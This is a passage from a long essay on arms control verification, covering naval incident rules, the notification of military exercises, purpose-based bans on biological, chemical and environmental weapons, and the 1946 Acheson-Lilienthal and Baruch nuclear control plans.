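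The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships. A fixed distance would be easier to check, but a captain could stay just outside it and still behave dangerously, or use it to keep a lawful observer away. The conflict between fixed distances and general standards of conduct was still unresolved 45 years later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

Verification is unusually simple because the ship that suffers the breach also witnesses it, so neither navy has to let inspectors aboard. The wronged country is still at peace, which gives it more ways to respond than a country attacked with gas. It can complain, raise the matter at the next review, or let its own crews commit similar breaches.

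The agreement's effect on the number of incidents is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. The best public evidence is testimony. In 1983, Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters, "It's worked very well." He said that when the Americans complained at a review about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped", and that the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. His examples are more credible because they are specific and include a concession by his own side, but he was also praising his own service's agreement.

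A lower count of incidents after 1972 would not by itself prove that the agreement worked. If 1,000 encounters a year produce 100 incidents, then 500 encounters would produce 50 even if the fleets behaved as before. Reporting can also inflate the count, since captains have more reason to report an incident once there is a meeting where it can be raised.

In April 1980, the United States sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and alleged six violations in eight days. One decision about where to send a ship can therefore add several incidents to the count. Two more incidents followed that month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, four months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. A Pentagon lawyer objected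 that the Soviets might call this a breach of the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The agreement applies only outside territorial waters. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union regarded as its own, and the two governments had to negotiate a separate understanding on passage through such waters. Eleven other NATO members made similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The United States and China set up consultations on maritime safety in 1998.

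### Announcing exercises

A surprise attack on land begins with massed troops, and an exercise gives a state an excuse to mass them. Warsaw Pact exercises in and around Czechoslovakia preceded the invasion of 1968. If states have to announce large exercises, an unannounced gathering of troops becomes suspicious in itself.

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political declaration by 35 states, contained a mild version of this rule. It covered Soviet territory only to a depth of 250 kilometres, and states could choose whether to invite observers. In 1984, the same states met in Stockholm to negotiate something stronger. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, they spent the first 18 months arguing over whether to adopt declarations of principle, as the Soviet Union wanted, or specific measures, as NATO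 wanted.

The negotiators reached agreement in September 1986, after NATO accepted higher thresholds than it wanted. NATO's military advisers did not expect the compromise to make much difference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm rules in 1990, and later versions lowered the thresholds. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the current thresholds.

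| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance notice** | 21 days, for more than 25,000 troops | 42 days, for 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days, for 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| **Foreign observers** | Optional | From 17,000 troops | From 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
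| **Inspections a state must accept** | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus visits to check its data on its forces |

Stockholm also constrained the largest exercises. States could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed it in a calendar by 15 November of the year before. They had to announce exercises with more than 75,000 troops a further year ahead. A state that massed 80,000 troops at a month's notice would therefore break a political commitment, even if its reasons were innocent.

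The decisive concession came in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. It had accepted inspectors in Antarctica in 1959 but had long refused to let foreigners check military activities on its own soil. The annual quota was three inspections, the same number that Khrushchev had offered for the test ban in 1963. The host could not refuse an inspection, even if it disputed the reasons for the request. It had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, concluded that no state could now mass forces without promptly having to account for them and accept inspection. The next year, the Soviet Union accepted far more intrusive inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

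Inspectors under the Stockholm rules learned little that the host wanted to keep secret. A team of at most four people had 48 hours to inspect an exercise area. They could survey it from the ground and the air, but had no right to enter military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft. They didn't need to enter them, because thousands of troops in the field are visible from outside. States could therefore accept the rules much more easily than they could have accepted a limit on stored weapons.

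### Small exercises and sudden ones

The Stockholm thresholds applied to troops in the same exercise "under a single operational command". A state could therefore avoid them by dividing an exercise on paper. Under the current thresholds, 24,000 troops in one exercise require both notice and observers. Two exercises of 12,000 require notice but no observers, and three of 8,000 require neither. Inspectors may see all 24,000 troops and still be unable to show that they belong to one exercise, because that depends on who commands them.

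Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just below the threshold at which they would have had to invite observers. Western officials suspected the true number was several times higher and that Russia was counting related exercises separately.

No-notice drills are a second way around the rule. When commanders call an exercise without warning their own troops, the state doesn't have to notify others until the exercise starts, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exception is reasonable because an army can't test its readiness for a surprise if it has to announce the exercise six weeks earlier. But an attacker also benefits from it. On 26 February 2014, Russia ordered a no-notice check of about 150,000 troops in its western and central regions while its forces were taking over Crimea.

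Frequent drills of this kind also make other unannounced troop concentrations weaker evidence of a planned attack. Suppose that 1% of large concentrations are preparations for an attack, and that an attacker would fail to give advance notice 80% of the time. If states with peaceful aims fail to give notice only 5% of the time, a lack of notice raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 14%. If they fail to give notice half the time, the probability rises only to about 1.6%.

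The thresholds also became less useful as armies shrank. In a 2010 article, *A new start for the Vienna Document*, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members maintain the document, admitted that the troop movements before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia had not even required an invitation to observers. The article also noted that states usually used up the three inspections early in the year.

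Russia and NATO members both wanted to update the document, but at different times. Before 2014 Russia made several proposals, but the United States and its allies showed no interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the treaty on conventional forces in 2007. Later in the decade NATO members became willing, but Russia no longer was, and in 2019 it rejected a set of changes from Germany and 33 other states.

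### Before the invasion of Ukraine

The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the asking state can request a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all the members. Several states tried to use this procedure in April 2021, when Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, and again that December. Russia told Ukraine that it was "not obliged" to explain, according to the news site Mamul.am.

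In January 2022, Russia stopped accepting inspections and cited the pandemic. The excuse was hard to disprove because many other states had given the same reason for declining to host inspectors since 2020.

On 10 February, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus how many troops and weapons were in a joint exercise with Russia that began that day. The encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* quotes the Russian ambassador to Belarus, who replied on television that the forces were below the notification limit and "therefore there is nothing to worry about". NATO's secretary general had said that about 30,000 Russian troops were expected in Belarus, more than three times the limit. On 24 February, Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine and advanced on Kyiv.

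The procedure produced questions and a public record of Russia's failure to answer them, but it did not obtain the information, get inspectors to the troops or delay the invasion. The notification threshold even let Russia say that it was following the rules. Douglas (2025), in *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security*, points out that states never designed these rules to prevent wars of aggression.

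### Whether such rules need goodwill

Douglas reports that politicians often see the OSCE's agreements as "fair-weather instruments" that work only between states that already want calm. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025) similarly finds that most of the organisation's tools succeed when the parties are still open to de-escalation or tired of fighting. Even the success at Stockholm fits this view, because the Soviet Union accepted inspection after Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to improve relations with the West. Better relations may have caused both the agreement and the calm that followed.

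Defenders can rightly reply that such rules are useful even when a state breaks them, because its refusals give warning and expose its intentions. The events of 2022 support this only modestly. Satellites had already photographed the Russian build-up, and the American government was publicly predicting an invasion. Governments that doubted the prediction were disputing Russia's intentions, and a refusal that Russia could blame on the pandemic did little to settle that dispute. Refusals are probably more useful to small states without satellites of their own, and to any government that has to persuade sceptical allies.

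The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a better answer to the objection. The superpowers' navies kept meeting in 1980, when relations were poor, because neither side wanted a collision to start a war. Rules on operations therefore require both sides to want to avoid the same outcome, but not general goodwill. They can prevent a war that nobody wants, but when one government has decided to attack, they can at best make that decision harder to hide.

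### What still operates in 2026

The Antarctic Treaty remains in force and has no expiry date.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement renews automatically, and neither government is known to have withdrawn. The two navies have at times missed several years of reviews. The U.S. Navy reported a review meeting in Moscow in July 2018, but it is much less certain that the navies have met regularly since 2022. The rules have not prevented dangerous encounters. In March 2023, a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone was lost.

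The Vienna Document is politically binding on all 57 OSCE members, but Russia has not implemented it since March 2022, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). Ukraine stopped reporting after Russia invaded, and other members stopped sending data to Russia and Belarus. Elsewhere the document works fairly well, and Douglas found that inspections and visits still took place every week. It has also lasted longer than the ceilings on tanks and other weapons in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, which Russia left in November 2023 and NATO members then suspended.

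Russia thus gives none of the document's warnings to the states that need them most. In April 2026, Russia's chief delegate to the Vienna arms control talks ruled out new measures unless the West abandoned what she called its "destructive course" (Zhdanova (2026), in *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*). In December she questioned whether the OSCE should have any part in future arms control, as Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) reports.

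## Bans defined by purpose: biological, chemical and environmental weapons

Inspectors can count troops without asking what they are for, but their job is harder when a weapons programme could be inside an ordinary factory. For example, a vaccine plant needs a 1,000-litre fermenter, a steel tank in which bacteria multiply in warm broth. A state that wanted anthrax weapons would need the same equipment and run it in much the same way. The two processes differ clearly only later, when the vaccine plant purifies its product and fills vials, while the weapons plant dries its product and fills bombs.

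A treaty that banned the fermentation tanks or bacteria used to make biological weapons would also block the production of vaccines that require them. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) therefore make legality depend on purpose instead of banning equipment or materials outright.

### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had already banned in 1925.

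The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose. It counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes are industry, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against chemical weapons; law enforcement; and military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

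An inspector applying this criterion to the fermenter has to ask which organism it contains, how much of that organism the plant makes, and whether any permitted purpose explains both the organism and the quantity.

The criterion's great strength is that it does not go out of date. A list of banned germs would miss any that were engineered after it was written. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the criterion covers even pathogens and toxins that nobody has discovered yet.

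A ban defined by purpose requires someone to judge intent, which is sometimes easy. Doctors inject botulinum toxin in billionths of a gram, so no state could justify a kilogram of it. But Goldblat (1997) points out in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the treaty's parties never agreed how much of any agent a peaceful purpose requires, and do not have to declare what they hold. Goldblat concludes that intentions, hostile or otherwise, cannot be verified.

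Inspectors can still learn something about intent. Rosenberg argues in *Allergic Reaction* that they can judge whether a plant's capabilities make sense for its stated purpose without knowing exactly what it is doing, as UN inspectors did in Iraq in the 1990s. Suppose a plant's fermenter can do 100 runs a year and its vaccine sales account for 40. If purchases of growth medium point to 90 runs, the operator would have to account for the other 50. If they point to 41, the extra run may have been a spoiled batch. The method can therefore expose a weapons programme only if it is large relative to the business that hides it.

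Tracking quantities of material, as nuclear inspectors do, would not help much with biological weapons. Inspectors can notice five missing kilograms of plutonium because plutonium does not multiply. A bacterial culture that doubles every hour grows about a millionfold in 20 hours (2²⁰), so one millilitre taken unnoticed could become 1,000 litres of equally dense culture by the next day.

### The Soviet programme

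The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the biological convention and declared that it had no biological weapons. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and other medical products while secretly working on weapons. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, Biopreparat installed ten 20,000-litre fermenters for producing anthrax, next to a civilian plant that served as cover.

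The convention gave states no way to check whether others were complying. According to Goldblat, its negotiators had thought this safe because biological weapons were unpredictable and of little use in combat. They therefore expected cheating to bring no significant advantage, but Soviet planners evidently disagreed.

The best chance to expose the programme came in April 1979, when a military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores and at least 66 people died. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a breach the following March. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. People do catch anthrax from meat, and outside scientists disagreed about the Soviet account for years. The convention allows a state to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russia admitted the breach only in 1992, after defectors from the programme had described it.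 *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts this as a failure of the convention, which relied on states to report on themselves.

In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, where witnesses described a yellow substance falling from aircraft. Later work did not support the accusation. Laboratories could not confirm the first positive tests, and some scientists found that the "yellow rain" was largely wild honeybee excrement. The biological convention has no impartial body that could clear a wrongly accused country.

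Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the convention's meetings since 2006, judges it more favorably. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he gives it much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators had feared. It probably deserves some, because it made the weapons illegitimate. But if the negotiators were right that the weapons were of little use, most states would have had little reason to build them anyway.

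### The protocol of 2001

In 1995, states began to negotiate a protocol to add compliance checks to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise text. Under this text, states would declare the facilities most relevant to the convention. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, ask for clarification if a declaration looked wrong, and investigate serious suspicions at short notice.

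About 55 states were taking part. When the July session opened, more than 50 of them supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the text even with changes. His speech, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gave four main reasons.

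Mahley's most serious objection was that the protocol would not work. Almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. States would declare what he called an almost random selection of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a country has 10,000 such sites, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year, a site picked at random has a 0.5% chance of a visit that year.

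Rosenberg had argued before the speech that states would have to declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme, in which case the selection would not be random. If our fermenter is in one of the 500 declared plants, its chance of a visit is 10% a year, or about 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵). Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's former deputy director for intelligence, who thought a state would not risk using a declared plant and would have to build a secret one without the cover of a commercial business.

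This is a good argument for a protocol with broad declarations, but a weaker one for the draft text, which exempted most pharmaceutical facilities. A state could have moved its fermenter to a genuine commercial plant that did not have to be declared. Rosenberg blames the United States for much of this weakness. American negotiators had opposed declaring any production plants except those that made vaccines, insisted on loopholes for biodefence sites and kept inspectors from taking samples on ordinary visits. Mahley had also told Congress in September 2000 that the United States had never expected the protocol to make the convention verifiable by its standards, and only wanted more transparency. It was therefore odd that the United States rejected the text ten months later partly because it would not improve verification.

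Mahley's second objection was that visits would expose commercial secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal how it keeps costs down. But the chemical convention already allowed more intrusive inspections, and in the same testimony to Congress Mahley had said that those inspections protected confidential information adequately. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits, all of which found that visits could be useful without giving away secrets. The trials are good evidence that visits can protect secrets, but they provide little evidence about whether visits would detect a weapons programme, since nobody at those plants was hiding one.

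The third objection concerned biodefence. The United States had the largest declared programme of any participant, and a full account of its defences would also show an attacker where the gaps were. In September 2001, the press revealed that American agencies had secretly run projects such as assembling a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily someone else could. The White House said that the work fully complied with the convention. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, disputed this, and that a Pentagon spokeswoman denied any link between the secrecy and the rejection of the protocol. Under a rule about purpose, the factory was lawful if its builders wanted to study a threat, but an inspector who found the same equipment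 in another country would have had good reason for alarm.

Mahley's final objection, the weakest of the four, was that some developing countries were using the talks to attack export controls, especially those of the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates restrictions on dual-use exports. These countries did propose abolishing such controls, but their proposals did not get into the text. The US Congress's auditors later found that the draft would not have weakened the controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003).

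Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. Whitehair and Brugger describe in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* how the delegations spent the rest of the session on a report of their proceedings, but failed to agree on it because they could not settle whether it should blame the United States. The session ended in the early hours of 18 August 2001.

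### Verification talks in 2026

The parties did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group decides by consensus. When its ninth session ended in August 2026, delegations had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of a draft report and had one week of negotiation left, scheduled for 7–11 December.

The percentage makes the talks look closer to verification than they are. On verification, the draft would have the 2027 review conference set up another working group to discuss what checks might be possible, but it would not create inspections. In February 2026, delegations disagreed over whether all the checks discussed would have to be legally binding, and the United States wanted to confine the discussion to the bans on acquiring and keeping weapons. Many others wanted it to cover more of the convention, and some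 of them wanted to include the promise to share peaceful biology. By August, delegations had settled most of the wording on what the new group might discuss.

Export controls are still in dispute, as they were in 2001. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, while exporters want to keep the final say. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls transfer controls deeply contested and expresses doubt that the progress in August was enough to finish on time. CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, although the United States also held up several paragraphs in August. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

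### Chemical weapons: the criterion plus lists

The chemical convention combines the general purpose criterion with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. The schedules specify what states must declare and guide inspections, but they do not define chemical weapons, as OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states. An unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends to poison people with it.

| | Typical contents | What the convention requires |
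|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | No more than one tonne in a whole country, for research, medicine or protection |
| **Schedule 2** | Thiodiglycol, used in some inks and in making mustard gas | Declaration of plants, for most of these chemicals above one tonne a year |
| **Schedule 3** | Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry uses in bulk | Declaration of plants that make over 30 tonnes a year |
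| **Unlisted organic chemicals** | Many ordinary industrial products | Declaration of plants that make over 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of certain kinds |

The chemical counterpart of the fermenter is a reactor that makes thiodiglycol. The OPCW's inspectors check that the state has declared the plant, that the amounts made, used and sold are consistent with the declaration, and that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. A team can usually do this in a few days by examining records and objects, without having to work out what the reactor's owner intends.

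Several facts about chemistry made this system possible. Mahley pointed out that only a limited number of plants make the immediate precursors of chemical weapons, because making them in many places would not pay. These substances are also so toxic and corrosive that the plants need recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant of this kind would be suspicious in itself, whereas an undeclared fermenter could belong to anyone. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, chemical weapons work is more distinguishable from civilian work than biological weapons work is. Chemicals also do not multiply as microbes do, so removing some from a stock leaves a lasting shortfall.

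The military usefulness of chemical weapons mattered too. They work quickly and fairly predictably, so states were afraid to give them up without proof that others had. Goldblat explains that negotiators considered a ban on possessing them impossible without elaborate and intrusive verification. Chemical companies also helped write the rules that protect their secrets.

But the contrast with the failed biological protocol is smaller than Mahley suggested. The OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year, and nearly 5,000 plants are subject to inspection. Inspectors return regularly to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals. Chance largely determines which of the other plants they visit, as it would have for biological plants under the protocol.

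### Challenge inspections

A party that suspects an undeclared site can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote (31 of its 41 members) within 12 hours. The accused state may negotiate the boundary of the area and conceal unrelated secrets, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

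No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though American officials have openly accused several parties of cheating. One likely reason is that a delay of four and a half days is long enough to clear out a small laboratory, and a government that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish. Suppose a government is 60% sure that a site is illegal, and inspectors would find proof at an illegal site only 30% of the time. After an inspection that finds nothing, the government should still be about 51% sure (0.42 / 0.82), but the accused state would present the result as proof that it had complied.

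An accuser also risks the other side demanding an inspection in return. The longer states leave the procedure unused, the more hostile a request would seem. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but it can't deter much if nobody expects states to use it.

### The record in Syria and Russia

The chemical convention's clearest success is destroying stockpiles. Each state must declare its weapons within 30 days of joining. States declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and inspectors verified the destruction of the last of them in July 2023, when the United States finished its share. The biological convention also required states to destroy their weapons, but only the United States announced that it had done so, and nobody verified its claim.

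Inspectors could verify that states destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, but not that they had declared them all. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later concluded that its government had used sarin again in 2017 and had repeatedly dropped chlorine. OPCW investigators attributed the chlorine attack on Douma on 7 April 2018, which killed 43 people, to the Syrian air force.

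Chlorine is on none of the schedules, because waterworks and factories everywhere use it. The general purpose criterion still applies to it. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm people. But its absence from the schedules matters a lot in practice, because no routine inspection would treat a cylinder of chlorine as suspicious.

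The response to Syria was slow. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had been assigning blame, and in 2018 the convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to give that task to the OPCW. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after it joined. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

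In September 2017 Russia finished destroying the stockpile it had declared under the convention, but it had never declared any novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. In March 2018 someone used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Skripal survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from novichok in a discarded perfume bottle. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

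No novichok was on the schedules at the time, but the general purpose criterion made the substance illegal anyway, so Russia could not argue that the treaty had a gap. This is the best example of the criterion's value. The parties added novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first time they had extended the lists. That did not prevent the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. An assassin needs so little nerve agent that inspectors looking for tonnes will not find it. States have mostly responded with their own sanctions. In July 2026, Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury attack and Navalny's death in prison in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

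### Weather as a weapon

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and muddy the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route. The operation became public, and in 1977 states signed a convention, usually called ENMOD, against the hostile use of environmental modification.

ENMOD forbids military or other hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, but only if their effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe" and they cause destruction, damage or injury to another party. It does not ban research, testing or possession. Nor does it ban cloud-seeding aircraft or cloud seeding itself, which farmers use against drought. The treaty therefore limits an activity, based on its purpose and the size of its effects.

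The negotiators recorded what they meant by the three adjectives. *Widespread* means covering several hundred square kilometres. *Long-lasting* means lasting for months, or about a season. *Severe* means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets. Meeting any one of these conditions is enough for the ban to apply, but a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires all three, because it forbids methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment.

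The threshold still leaves much hostile weather modification lawful. An air force could flood 50 square kilometres of an enemy's roads for a week without breaching the ban, provided the damage was not severe, and it would gain experience for a larger attack. Some states objected to the threshold for this reason during the negotiations.

Attribution would be difficult even for a large operation. The American flights covered far more than several hundred square kilometres, but an accuser would have to show that the seeding had caused the rain, and even the Pentagon could only estimate how much it had added. Inspectors looking for biological weapons can at least take a sample from a fermenter, but no one can observe how much rain would have fallen without the seeding.

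A state that suspects a breach of ENMOD can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, which may report facts but may not vote on matters of substance. The state can also complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action against itself. No party is known to have used either procedure. Fewer than 80 states have joined ENMOD, compared with 193 for the chemical convention. ENMOD has never been clearly tested, probably because armies have easier ways to do damage than changing the weather.

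### What the lists added

The chemical schedules let inspectors identify some breaches without judging intent. The convention allows a country only one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, so five tonnes of sarin is a breach whatever the owner says about motives. Above the one-tonne limit, the purpose-based ban works like an object-based one. The biological convention and ENMOD have no such numerical limits, so an accuser has to argue about justification or effects from the start.

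Lists alone would have been worse than the criterion alone, because chlorine attacks would have been lawful under the convention, and so would novichok attacks until 2019. The drafters avoided this by using the lists only to direct inspections and defining a weapon by the criterion. Detection remains weak. In both Syria and Salisbury, the evidence came from victims and from samples taken after an attack, not from routine visits to industry.

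The comparison probably overstates somewhat how much the lists helped. States were willing to negotiate them and pay for inspectors because they took chemical weapons seriously as a military threat, and the same concern would have made them watch each other closely anyway. They also had large stockpiles to destroy, which gave the OPCW's inspectors a task they could complete.

Schedules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention would be less useful for biology. Negotiators could agree on a list of dangerous pathogens, as export-control officials already have, and inspectors would then know what to look for in a fermenter. But a plant could empty and sterilise the tank before the visit, keep one vial in a freezer, and grow the culture again afterwards. A state that wanted tonnes of mustard gas, by contrast, would still have to explain where its thiodiglycol, a precursor, had gone.

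## Limits on production and research: nuclear technology

The biological and chemical conventions leave dual-use plants under national control, so someone has to judge what each plant is for. In 1946, five American advisers proposed avoiding that judgment for nuclear energy. States would give up every activity that could easily lead to a bomb, and an international authority would carry out those activities for them.

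### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) considered and rejected the common idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check. Five advisers wrote it for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, was its physicist, and the other three were company executives.

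Their first reason was that peaceful and military programmes share most of their stages. Both need uranium. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs. Under a treaty that outlawed only bombs, each state could lawfully complete most of the steps toward a bomb, and its rivals would have to trust it to stop there. States that feared a rival was cheating would have a reason to start secret work of their own.

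The advisers concluded unanimously that inspectors could not remove this fear if states kept running the plants. Inspectors would have to cover every stage from mine to weapon. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search for a plant that used a process unknown to them. A single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists and probably students were working. Few good scientists would want a job looking for bad faith, and the people they inspected would resent them.

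Barnard and colleagues sorted nuclear activities by how much they helped with three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and making that into a weapon. They called an activity "dangerous" if it solved one of these problems, or could do so after small changes.

| Dangerous: only the authority may do it | Safe: open to states and companies, mostly under licence |
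|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which is hard to use in a bomb |
| Research on nuclear explosives | Other nuclear research |

The authority would own the world's uranium and lease out fuel for the safe uses. A state would break the rules simply by opening a uranium mine because, in the report's words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Suppose a country has 20 lawful mines and one of them supplies a secret bomb programme. Inspectors would have to follow the ore from all 20. If the authority owned those mines instead, any other mine would be a breach, and a satellite photograph might be enough to prove it.

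The plan thus replaced a limit on purposes with a limit on activities. It would still have kept the civilian benefits of nuclear technology, because the authority itself would have mined the uranium and generated the power. A ban on all motor vehicles to prevent tank production, by contrast, would also end their civilian use.

The plan also depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. Rich deposits occur only in particular kinds of rock, so the authority's geologists would not have to search everywhere.

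### Weak points in the plan

The advisers did not want the authority to control everything. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warns that a total monopoly would be "hard to live under" and might cause the scheme to lose its support. But much of the field depended on the dangerous activities. For every kilowatt from a safe power reactor, the authority would have to generate about one more in the dangerous reactors that made the fuel.

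The line between safe and dangerous activities would also move. The report relies heavily on denaturing, which means mixing plutonium or enriched uranium with material that makes it unsuitable for bombs. It estimates that a state that diverted the denatured fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. Within three months, the American negotiator said that the public had overestimated denaturing. The advisers foresaw that enrichment plants might someday be smaller and use less power than the wartime ones at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Gas centrifuges later made the plants much smaller and therefore much easier to hide.

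The authority's plants would have to be on some state's territory, and that state could seize them, as it could have seized the internationally owned airliners that France proposed in 1932. The advisers proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world so that no state would gain much more than its rivals from a seizure. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, so the plan could give other states time to react, but it could not prevent a determined state from building a bomb.

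Most surprisingly, the advisers wanted weapons research to continue, but only within the authority. They thought that a general prohibition would be hard to enforce, and that ignorance of what was possible would itself be dangerous. By studying nuclear explosives, the authority would be the first to learn if some new material or method belonged on the dangerous list. This is a serious argument, but the authority would have recruited its staff from many countries, and bomb designers who went home would have taken their knowledge with them.

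### Baruch, Gromyko and who should go first

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the authority and its exclusive right to study explosives. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch's one major change was to add provisions for enforcement, which the original plan had deliberately omitted to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. Under his proposal, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

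Baruch argued that delay could be fatal. Once the authority had built plants in several countries, a state that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. A veto, or even a long debate, could use up the warning time the plan was meant to provide. The Soviet Union, though, was usually outnumbered at the United Nations and saw the veto as its protection.

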